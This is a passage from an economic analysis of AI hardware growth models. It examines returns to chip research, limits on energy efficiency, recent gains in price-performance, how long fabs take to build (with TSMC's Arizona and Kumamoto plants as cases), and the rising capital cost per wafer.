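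With a return of 5.2, growth of 17% a year in research spending eventually produces growth of 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, in FLOP per dollar, which doubles it about every nine months. But the return applies to cumulative spending, which responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If spending has grown at 4% a year for a long time, the total to date equals 25 years of spending at the current rate, so a few years of larger budgets add little. The table shows what happens if annual spending switches from 4% to 17% growth, ignoring physical limits and any research done by AI.

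| Years after the switch | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 21% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 55% |
| 20 | 15.3% | 80% |

Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years. In that time, faster growth in ordinary research spending would raise the rate of chip progress only from 21% to 30% a year. If λ is below 1, the lag is even longer.

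Unlike the time it takes to build a fab, this lag comes mostly from the assumption that budgets grow smoothly. Davidson worried that his model was too conservative because it left out a one-time jump in spending. He argued that anyone spending $1 trillion on computing for a training run should be willing to pay $500 billion to double FLOP per dollar, while the whole semiconductor industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research. If spending rose fivefold at once and λ were 1, progress would immediately be five times as fast. With Davidson's rough guess of two thirds for λ, it would be 2.9 times as fast, or about 61% a year instead of 21%. The achievable gain depends on whether the industry could find enough capable researchers and laboratories.

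### How 5.2 became 1.8 in GATE

*GATE* also starts from Davidson's 5.2, but its default settings imply a much lower return. Epoch AI first needed a value for λ and took 0.4 from a study of Stockfish, a chess program, because that study had by far the best data. To get a return of 5.2, it set φ to 0.4 ÷ 5.2, or 0.0769. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, reasoning that a given percentage increase in research money buys a smaller percentage increase in research labour. That made λ 0.14, but φ stayed the same. The return to money is therefore

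0.14 ÷ 0.0769 ≈ 1.8

Davidson measured research in dollars, so 5.2 was already a return to money and did not need this adjustment, which would make sense for a return to research labour. Keeping the return at 5.2 with a λ of 0.14 would require a φ of about 0.027. With the adjustment, if research spending grows 17% a year, price-performance grows 31% a year in the long run in GATE, compared with 88% in Davidson's model, even before physical limits.

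The low λ has a larger effect in the short run. In GATE, spending on hardware research starts at $100 billion a year, and price-performance at first grows by 27.5% a year. Raising the budget tenfold, to $1 trillion, multiplies that growth rate by 10^0.14, or 1.38, to about 38% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy about 5.2 times as much computing power as at the start, instead of 3.5 times with the original budget. The extra $4.5 trillion of spending would therefore improve the price-performance of new chips by about 50%.

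With Davidson's λ of two thirds, the same tenfold increase would make progress 4.6 times as fast. His value is a guess and GATE's comes from chess software, so neither is supported by chip data. For a planner who needs results soon, this disagreement matters more than whether the long-run return is 4 or 7. If GATE is right, spending more on research is a poor way to make up for a shortage of fabs.

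### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research the same industry needed to keep up Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. They measured research effort as the number of skilled workers that the industry's research budgets could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Since the growth rate of transistor counts held steady, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971.

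The result depends on which research counts. Research effort across the whole industry rose 8-fold under the narrowest measure and 26-fold under the broadest. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, mainly because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

Dividing the 35% annual growth in transistor counts by the 6.8% growth in research effort gives a return of about 5.1, almost the same as Davidson's, so this is not evidence of poor returns. The narrow and broad measures give 7.3 and 4.6. Over 43 years, transistor counts rose roughly three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. With a return of 5.2, each doubling takes only 14% more research than the one before. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of only about 0.3.

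The close match between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson used the same spending data. The estimates do measure progress differently, since transistor counts don't measure price. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip improves value for money less if the fabs that make it cost more to build.

Bloom and colleagues' result also implies that chip progress would slow if research spending stopped growing. In Davidson's version of the equation, progress in FLOP per dollar would fall from 21% a year to about 15% within ten years. The models' forecasts of better chips therefore depend on people or AIs doing more research every year.

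### The ceiling on efficiency

Past returns can't continue indefinitely, because each operation takes some energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors. It considers the main energy uses of a processor designed purely for efficiency, including the energy lost in the wires between transistors. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule using 4-bit numbers, about 200 times as efficient as processors at the time. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

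Other technologies could go further. In Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, the six orders of magnitude of possible improvement in chip technology depend on approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. That would take a different kind of chip and probably different factories.

*GATE* converts the CMOS limit into a limit on price-performance. Epoch AI assumed that the price of electricity could fall tenfold, to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar would buy about 10²⁴ operations. Over a ten-year hardware life, that is 10²³ operations a year per dollar, or 100,000 times the starting level. The model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of these five orders of magnitude that remains. Each tenfold improvement therefore lowers the growth rate by a fifth of its original value, and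 φ slows progress further. With constant research spending, growth falls from 27.5% to about 18% after the first tenfold improvement.

The 100,000-fold room for improvement is about 500 times the 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. Part of the difference arises because GATE starts from the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, whereas the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this change accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 30 requires hardware that costs far less relative to the power it uses. Cheaper fabs or longer-lasting chips could help, but a limit on energy efficiency is little evidence of whether either is possible.

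Davidson also makes returns fall as chips approach their limits. He found that this hardly affected his results if the ceiling was at least 10²⁵ operations per dollar. GATE's default ceiling is ten times lower, and with a ceiling that low, the falling returns might matter in his model too.

### Fewer bits per number

A processor can do more operations a second if each number has fewer bits, and AI often tolerates the loss of accuracy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out this gain. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware grew 36% a year. Tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, and number formats designed for AI brought further gains.

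Developers can gain from halving numerical precision only a few times. Once they have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit. A forecast that extends the past trend of falling precision will therefore be too optimistic, but one based on the price of 32-bit computation leaves out gains that AI companies have already had.

### Faster progress since 2023

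Epoch AI's estimate, the newest, avoids the problem by measuring each chip's performance as operations per second times bits per operation. It covers 24 AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The continuously compounded rate is about 40%, above Davidson's 28% and GATE's 27.5%.

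Most of the gain came from one generation of chips. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. But Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years.

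These figures depend partly on who sells the chips. Google's TPU v6e offers about 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's newer GB300 offers only 2.3 times. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's high margin. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise measured progress even if no chip improved. Operations per wafer are a better guide to the supply of computing power than operations per dollar, because a lower profit margin doesn't increase the number of chips a fab can make.

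The recent acceleration does not by itself show that research has become more productive, because the AI boom probably raised research spending too. Dividing the new 40% by Davidson's 5.4% growth in research spending would give a return of 7.4, above his whole range. If cumulative spending instead grew at 8% in these years, the return would be 5.

### AI as a chip designer

AI could raise the amount of chip research much faster than hiring can. In a simple version of Davidson's model, equipment and laboratories account for 30% of research input and cognitive tasks for 70%, and AI gradually takes over those tasks. Suppose effective compute doubles about every eight months, a continuously compounded growth rate of 100% a year. Once AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, it adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100%, or 17.5 percentage points, to the annual growth of research input. That is about as much as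 human research adds after the wake-up. Bottlenecks would somewhat delay the point at which AI adds this much.

With AI doing all the thinking, progress would accelerate without extra laboratories only if the return to cognitive work alone were above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from a return of about 5 and assume that human thinking makes up 60% of research input, which gives a return to cognitive work of 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, then reduce it to about 4 because returns have been falling. They reduce it further for physical limits but still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

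With GATE's return of 1.8, the same steps give about 1.1 for thinking alone, 2.2 after the doubling and 1.5 after the reduction, before any allowance for physical limits. Acceleration would then depend on the doubling, which is the least certain step. So the confusion over whether 5.2 is a return to money or to labour affects the case for acceleration as well as GATE's forecasts of chip prices.

GATE does not explicitly model AI chip designers. AI makes the economy richer, which pays for more research, but a given research budget produces the same progress whether people or AI do the work. If companies could turn money directly into AI researchers, the 0.35 adjustment would no longer be needed and λ would return to 0.4. A tenfold increase in the budget would then raise progress from 27.5% a year to 69%, rather than to 38%.

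All of these figures come from what human researchers achieved. Davidson and colleagues give no measurements of how much time AI has saved on a real chip, and even a large saving in design time might shorten development only modestly. Suppose a new chip takes two years to develop, half for design and half for making and testing prototypes. AI that finished the design instantly would cut the total to one year, and better design skills could cut it further only if simulations replaced some of the prototypes. Mass production takes additional time.

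AI could probably shorten development most for new designs that existing fabs can make. Researchers have to test a new manufacturing process on real wafers, with machines that may not exist yet. Much of the long-run growth behind the 5.2 estimate came from such processes, which packed more transistors onto each chip. If AI speeds up design but not process development, returns could be high at first and then fall as designers run out of ways to improve the chips that current fabs can make.

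## Fab construction times: 635 projects and TSMC's plant in Arizona

Fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or just under 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey (2021) calculated this average for CSET in *No Permits, No Fabs*, using about 635 projects around the world. The regional averages run from 1.6 to 2.1 years, close to the 1.6 to 2.2 years that Epoch AI used in GATE. But a leading-edge fab usually takes longer, and VerWey's average excludes the time before construction and after production starts. Going from the decision to build to full output takes roughly three and a half years in Taiwan and more than five in the United States.

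### What the 682 days include

VerWey took the dates from World Fab Forecast, an industry database, and counted only new fabs, not expansions of old ones.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 1.6 |
| South Korea | 620 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 1.8 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 1.9 |
| China | 701 | 1.9 |
| Americas | 736 | 2.0 |
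| Southeast Asia | 781 | 2.1 |

In the United States, the average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, in 675 days on average. Size seems to have little effect on construction time. Fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region.

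VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. Clean Air Act permits for large projects can take 12 to 18 months, and federal environmental reviews of all kinds of projects took 4.5 years on average. But delays before construction can't explain the 918 days, because VerWey's count starts when construction does. Permits and inspections during construction may explain some of the increase, and so may inexperience, since American builders had so few fabs to work on.

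Some projects are delayed for years before construction starts, and VerWey's data exclude that time. SK Hynix chose a site in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2019. According to Asia Business Daily's *Opening Ceremony of TSMC Kumamoto Plant on the 24th*, complaints about the environmental assessment delayed the project by 11 months, compensation for land and property by 18 months, and the water supply by a year. By early 2024, the expected opening had slipped to 2027, eight years after SK Hynix chose the site. If construction then took the Korean average of 620 days, Yongin would still look like a fast project in VerWey's data.

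The count also excludes any time the owner spent waiting for tools before construction, as well as the ramp-up in production. VerWey included only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so the slowest projects of the late 2010s are missing. Many of the 635 fabs made older kinds of chips. A TSMC spokesperson, quoted in EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*, said that an advanced fab on the scale of its Arizona plant typically takes two and a half to three years to build. That is 8 to 14 months longer than VerWey's average.

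### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC (2020) announced the plant in May 2020. It planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) celebrated the arrival of the first tools and still expected production to start in 2024.

Installing the tools was harder. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025, saying that too few workers had the skills to install equipment in a fab (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). TSMC brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan, and local unions urged the immigration authorities to block their visas.

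In *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America*, Goodman describes permits as another cause of delay. In Taiwan's industrial zones, a fab generally needs one permit from a central authority. In Arizona, TSMC needed thousands of approvals from the city, county, state and federal governments. Phoenix had never had such a plant, so TSMC spent $35 million on experts who helped officials write about 18,000 rules. In Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, one builder said that an electrical inspection he had expected to take a day took three months. Another recalled contractors yelling at each other because each wanted to do their part first.

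TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, about four and a half years after announcing the plant and three and a half after construction began. TSMC had announced a delay, but production still started in the year it originally gave.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the plant took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*. If Wei was counting from the start of construction to production, a Taiwanese fab would take at most about 21 months, well below the spokesperson's two and a half to three years. Wei may have meant only the permits and the building. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, also finds that the permits and the building take twice as long in the United States.

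In October 2024, the share of working chips from TSMC's Arizona fab was about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese fabs. But Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, note that TSMC had already used the same process in Taiwan for more than two years. Most of the early chips were also small, about 100 square millimetres compared with nearly 800 for Nvidia's largest, and a small chip is less likely to contain a defect. So Arizona's record shows how long it takes to copy a proven process, and a new one would probably take longer. Even with a proven process, the fab was still ramping up in July 2026, more than a year and a half after volume production began, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

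### A faster project in Japan

TSMC announced a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021 and broke ground in April 2022. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024) reported that mass production started in December 2024, although Patel and colleagues date high-volume production to 2025. The earlier date puts production 32 months after groundbreaking, about a year sooner than in Arizona.

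The Taipei Times (2024) reports that the contractor, Kajima, hired 7,000 workers and kept the site running day and night. Jobs that normally paid ¥30,000 paid ¥50,000. Sony, a partner in the project, had a factory nearby and helped TSMC get permits, water, electricity and engineers. The town had set the land aside in 2018 in case Sony wanted to expand. The outer walls were finished in December 2023, and engineers then installed the tools in four shifts a day.

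Kumamoto makes chips with older processes, from 28 to 12 nanometres, which need fewer steps than the process used in Arizona. The project still took 13 months longer than VerWey's Japanese average of 584 days. Since Kumamoto is known for its speed, that average is probably too low for large fabs built today.

The rush brought so many workers and vehicles to the farming town that its roads were constantly jammed. Fortune (2025) reported that Wei blamed worsening traffic for delays to a second Kumamoto fab. TSMC had planned to start building it by the end of 2024. According to TechNode (2025), construction began in October 2025, with production still expected by the end of 2027.

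### Later phases in Arizona

| | First Arizona fab | Kumamoto | Second Arizona fab | Third Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2021 | April 2022 | By December 2022 | April 2025 |
| Tools start to arrive | December 2022 | Around December 2023 | Late 2026 (planned) | September 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | December 2024 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
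| Years from construction to production | 3.6 | 2.7 | Nearly 5 | Up to about 5 |

TSMC first expected the second Arizona fab to start production in 2026, and later in 2027 or 2028. It finished the building in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but Chen reported that the tools would not start to arrive until the fourth quarter of 2026, about 18 months later. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that in January 2026 Wei moved the start of production up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. If customers could bring the date forward, construction alone had not determined it. Some of the 635 projects in VerWey's data probably include similar waits, so the averages partly reflect how urgently owners wanted the chips.

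TSMC started building the third fab within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. By April 2026, it had begun early work on the fourth. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026 and that there is no public date for production.

According to New Electronics, TSMC wants to cut construction of later phases to two years. The schedule for the third fab doesn't yet reflect that goal. It allows 29 months from groundbreaking to the first tools, compared with 20 months for the first fab.

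### From the decision to full output

Exyte estimates that builders in Taiwan start construction six months after work on permits and design begins, and finish the building 13 months later (Tom's Hardware, *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*). For the United States, the estimates are 14 and 24 months. Design work continues for the first six or seven months of construction.

The table combines these estimates with the histories of TSMC's fabs. The three months for processing a wafer is a round figure for leading-edge chips. The one-year ramp is an assumption, and it looks optimistic given the Arizona plant's history.

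| Stage | Time in months | Must wait for | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and preparing a site | From almost none to several years | The decision to build | Early design |
| Permits and design before construction | 6 in Taiwan, 14 in the US | A site | Tool orders |
| Delivery of lithography tools | 12–18 | An order | Permits, design and construction |
| Building, power, water, gas and air systems | 13 in Taiwan, 24 in the US | Construction permits | Detailed design and tool delivery |
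| Installing tools and getting the process to work | 12 in Kumamoto, 24 in Arizona | A clean, stable building and delivered tools | Staff training and tests of local chemicals |
| Processing a batch of wafers (partly included in the stage above) | About 3 | A complete set of tools | Other batches and installation of more tools |
| Ramp to full output | 12 or more | A working process and customers' approval of their chips | Installation of more tools |

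With a site ready, a Taiwanese fab that installs its tools as quickly as Kumamoto starts volume production after 31 months (6 + 13 + 12) and reaches full output after 43 months, or about 3.6 years. An American fab starts volume production after 50 to 62 months and reaches full output after 62 to 74 months, or 5.2 to 6.2 years. The first Arizona fab took about 54 months from its announcement to volume production, which is within the 50 to 62 month range.

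Tool delivery doesn't add to these totals if the chipmaker orders early enough. A chipmaker building in Taiwan would have to order lithography tools that take 18 months to arrive almost as soon as it decided to build. The construction company Austin Commercial (2026) also recommends ordering specialty tools, cleanroom systems and gas and chemical equipment early to keep a fab on schedule.

Other steps can't overlap so easily. Before the tools can move in, builders have to finish the building's systems and show that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Engineers then need enough tools to take a wafer through the whole process, which has thousands of steps. If the first wafers have a fault that appears only at the end, engineers find it after about three months, and testing the fix on new wafers takes another three. Testing parts of the process separately can save time. According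 to GeekRadar, customers also have to test their own designs on the new line.

Epoch AI estimates that filling an existing building with tools takes about two years. That is 26 to 38 months faster than building a new fab in the United States, but only 7 months faster than building one in Taiwan. If the tools have also arrived, production could start in about a year. The plan for the second Arizona fab allows 7 to 14 months between the first tools and volume production.

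A new building on an existing site is a middle case, because the land and some of the utilities are already there. When Exyte expanded a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore, the first tool entered the building 12 months after the first foundation pile went in.

Chipmakers could therefore prepare for a surge in demand by keeping empty buildings ready. The building accounts for 20% to 40% of the capital cost of a new fab, according to VerWey, so keeping empty buildings would cost much less than keeping spare fabs. In Taiwan, this would save little time unless chipmakers also ordered tools in advance.

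### What could be faster

Money can speed up construction. Besides the higher pay in Kumamoto, one example is the fab that Kajima built for the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus through a Hokkaido winter, covering the ground with heated tents (Fortune, 2024). Night and weekend work cost at least 25% more. These premiums are far smaller than the multiples GATE applies to rapid expansion, but Kumamoto could draw construction workers from all over Japan. If every chipmaker tried this at once, they would bid for the same workers. Wei told President Trump in 2025 that it would be "very, very difficult" to complete TSMC's $100 billion Arizona expansion in five years, because of a shortage of skilled labour.

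Permit reform could save less time than the American complaints suggest. Exyte's totals for permits, design and construction are 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Only 8 months of that difference come before construction, and design takes up some of them. The other 11 come during construction, where faster inspections would help, but night shifts and experience also matter. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the builders do this work every day. Taiwan already limits how long officials can spend on some permits, and TSMC has more than 90% of its capacity there, so American reforms would not speed up most of its current expansion.

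Automated construction could help more. A typical leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, and its roughly 2,000 tools need around 50 connections each, or 100,000 in all. Robots with the necessary skills could work around the clock and relieve the shortage of installers that delayed the Arizona plant. Exyte also proposes testing a digital model of the plant before construction, so that builders find faults while they are still cheap to correct.

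Even if permits and construction took no time, a chipmaker would wait 12 to 18 months for new lithography tools, unless robots sped up the toolmakers' factories too. If installation were also instant and engineers needed two full rounds of test wafers, volume production would start after 18 to 24 months, compared with 31 months in Taiwan today. If the chipmaker already had the tools in storage, production could start after about six months, the time needed for the test wafers. More construction workers or robots would not shorten those six months, although engineers could by moving test wafers ahead of others in the queue.

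A new manufacturing process adds further delay. Wei said that production has to ramp up first near TSMC's researchers in Taiwan because the process is so complicated. Other sites can copy it only once it works, so the quickest way to get more chips is to build fabs for a process that TSMC already runs.

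## Capital cost per wafer, from older processes to 2 nanometres

A chipmaker has to invest almost $50,000 in buildings and machines to make one more wafer a year with a 2-nanometre (2 nm) process. This capital cost per wafer has risen about 2.7-fold since 2015. The increase makes new capacity harder to finance but adds little to the price of an AI chip, because the factory accounts for only a small share of that price. Names such as "2 nm" identify a generation of manufacturing process and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.

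### The investment behind one wafer a year

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Khan and Mann, CSET, 2020) estimates the capital cost per wafer for several TSMC processes. It divides the cost of building and equipping a fab by the number of wafers the fab can process in a year.

Later estimates usually give the cost of a fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts it at about $16 billion for 5 nm and $28–30 billion for 2 nm and its 1.6 nm successor, A16. The consultancy IBS estimates about $20 billion for 3 nm and $28 billion for 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*.

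| Process | Start of production | Capital cost per yearly wafer, 2020 report | Capital cost per yearly wafer, later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $11,220 | – |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $13,169 | – |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $14,267 | – |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,746 | $26,700 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | – | $33,300 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | – | $46,700–50,000 |

The two columns give different figures for 5 nm. Khan and Mann's is close to the cost TSMC announced for its first 5 nm fabs, about $17 billion for 80,000 wafers a month according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). But Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, warns that such announcements are often aspirational and that fabs often need more investment to reach their final capacity. Jones, whose company sells cost models to chipmakers, found that Khan and Mann's capital costs moved further from his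 own with each newer process. Khan and Mann's 5 nm figure is probably too low, so it's safer to compare figures within a column.

The cost rose 49% from 2015 to 2020 in the first column and 75–88% from 2020 to 2025 in the second. The first column is in 2020 dollars, but the later estimates don't seem to be adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter in the second period, so the real increase was 40–50%. The real cost has therefore risen about 8% a year in both periods, doubling about every nine years.

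Jones says that Khan and Mann fitted an exponential curve to the costs of TSMC's fabs and used each process's date to take its cost from the curve. The figures in the first column therefore rise by exactly 8.3% a year, and their smoothness is not evidence of a steady trend. Intel's figures provide better support. In Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2017), Intel's cost of processing a given area of silicon rises 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, or 7.9% a year, though this cost includes labour and materials as well as capital.

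Before 2002, chipmakers kept the cost per area down by periodically switching to larger wafers. They expected to switch again, from 300 to 450 millimetres, around the time of the 22 nm process in 2012, but never did.

### Rock's law

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. According to Conversable Economist (2025), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore attributed it to Intel board member Arthur Rock. The law described the industry's first decades well. Quartz (2026) reports that a fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and $14 billion in 2015, which implies a doubling about every 3.7 years.

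Costs have since risen much more slowly. Rock's law would put the cost of a fab at about $79 billion in 2025, but a 2 nm fab for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion. TSMC's $165 billion Arizona campus, which Quartz considers a match for the law, consists of six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre rather than a single fab.

Rock's law is also a poor guide to chip supply, because it ignores how many wafers a fab makes. A fab that costs twice as much but makes twice as many wafers doesn't hold back growth. Under Rock's law, the cost of a fab doubles every four years, or rises about 19% a year. If the capital cost per wafer rises 8% a year, the number of wafers each fab makes would have to rise about 10% a year to account for the rest.

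### More machinery for each wafer

According to Quartz, machines account for 70–80% of a fab's cost and the building for the rest. At Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, the split is $11 billion for machines and $6 billion for construction.

Nearly two thirds of the building's cost goes on services such as air conditioning, exhaust systems and ultrapure water. The most advanced fabs allow no more than ten particles in a cubic metre of air. Their floors must not vibrate faster than about three micrometres a second, so builders separate the foundations under the machines from the rest of the structure. Semiconductor Digest reports that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while machines cost about the same. If construction makes up a quarter of the total cost in Taiwan, an American fab costs 25% more.

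The rise in cost from one process to the next comes mostly from the machines. A wafer passes through the same kinds of machine many times. If a new process needs 20% more passes on every machine, the same equipment makes a sixth fewer wafers.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns with short-wavelength light, is the best-known example. The 5 nm process uses up to 14 EUV exposures per wafer. Patel and Ahmad give about 25 for TSMC's first 3 nm process and 19 for the cheaper version that followed. EUV machines have also become more expensive. Tom's Hardware gives prices of €100–120 million for early models and €140–170 million for later ones.

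IBS attributes the extra $8 billion for a 2 nm fab to additional EUV machines, but the machines can't account for most of it. At the $183 million that Quartz gives for a standard EUV machine, $8 billion would buy 44, as many as ASML sold worldwide in 2024. If each machine handles 135 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 25 times needs only about 14 machines, which would cost about $2.6 billion.

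Other equipment probably matters more. Machines that etch the wafer or deposit thin layers on it account for 40–50% of equipment spending, and the 2 nm process uses a new transistor structure. Bajarin reports that chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment at the last major change of process but far less at the newest ones. Lower reuse raises the cost of upgrading an old fab, but not of equipping a new one.

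ASML's newest lithography machines, called High-NA, have wider optics that print finer lines in one exposure. They cost about $380 million each according to Quartz, and up to $400 million according to DIGITIMES. Intel now uses them in volume production for some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026) reports that the machines were available 84% of the time in July 2026 and that ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year.

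TSMC has decided against using High-NA lithography machines for its latest processes because of their cost. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that SemiAnalysis analysts expect TSMC to wait until about 2029 or 2030, because a standard machine can print equally fine lines in two exposures. Two exposures on a $183 million machine require about as much capital as one exposure on a $380 million machine of the same speed, so High-NA's higher price need not raise the capital cost per wafer.

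Large AI chips benefit less from High-NA machines, which print a smaller area at a time. These machines have to print a very large chip in two parts and stitch the parts together, which lowers the planned speed of one upcoming model from 190 wafers an hour to 160. TSMC and ASML want to introduce larger photomasks, the templates for the patterns, and ASML (2026) expects them to be ready for production by 2033.

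### Computing per wafer

The capital cost per wafer is only half of what a growth model needs:

cost per unit of computing = cost per wafer ÷ computing per wafer

Computing gets cheaper as long as computing per wafer rises faster than cost per wafer. Between 2002 and 2014, Intel's transistors shrank to about 4% of their original area, so the cost per transistor fell by 89% even though the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose to 2.5 times its original level. Flamm suspects that Intel's figures are partly a smoothed trend, because the reported area shrinks by the same 38% in each of five generations.

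Density has since improved more slowly. Patel and Ahmad estimate that wafers made with the cheaper 3 nm process cost about 35% more than 5 nm wafers. In the best case, the 3 nm wafers hold 56% more transistors, so a dollar buys about 15% more of them. Most designs gain only about 30%, partly because memory cells on the chip hardly shrink any more. For those designs, a dollar buys slightly fewer transistors than at 5 nm.

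Suppose the capital cost per wafer rises 40% with each new process, as IBS estimates for the step from 3 nm to 2 nm. The table compares what a dollar of fab investment buys before and after three such steps. The second and third rows use Patel and Ahmad's best and typical density gains as the gain in computing per wafer.

| Gain in computing per wafer at each step | Wafer capacity per dollar | Computing per wafer | Computing capacity per dollar |
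|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 56% | 0.36 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

If computing per wafer doubles at each step, the investment buys almost three times as much computing. If computing per wafer rises by 30% at each step, the investment buys a fifth less, even though each wafer provides more than twice as much.

Chipmakers can instead build more fabs for an older process, and designers can often get more computing out of the same transistors. Flamm describes how Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm process for graphics chips and stayed with 28 nm for five years. GATE and Davidson's model use a past trend in price-performance that includes such design gains.

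Bajarin estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip will roughly double, from about $5.40 at 5 nm to about $11 at A16. AI companies still want the newer chips because they do more work per watt, which is valuable when power is scarce.

### What the same investment buys

At $26,700 per wafer of annual capacity, $100 billion pays for about 3.7 million wafers a year, compared with 2.1 million at the 2 nm cost of $46,700. If the capital cost per wafer rises 8% a year, investment has to grow 8% a year to add the same amount of capacity each year. To keep wafer capacity growing at Davidson's 22% a year, continuously compounded, investment would eventually have to grow about 30% a year.

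Where the money comes from is important, because chipmakers pay for most fabs out of their own revenue. TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on capital investment, according to Conversable Economist. If all of it went into more capacity for the same process, capacity could grow each year by

share of revenue invested × price of a wafer ÷ capital cost per yearly wafer

With a share of 40% and Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 per wafer, a 5 nm fab could finance growth of 26% a year. At $20,000 per wafer, a 3 nm fab could finance 24%. For 2 nm, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives a rumoured price of $30,000, which again implies 26%. These rates are upper limits, because TSMC also has to pay for packaging, upgrades and older processes. They are similar because wafer prices have risen about as fast as capital costs. At the 5 nm price, a 2 nm fab could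 finance growth of only 15% a year.

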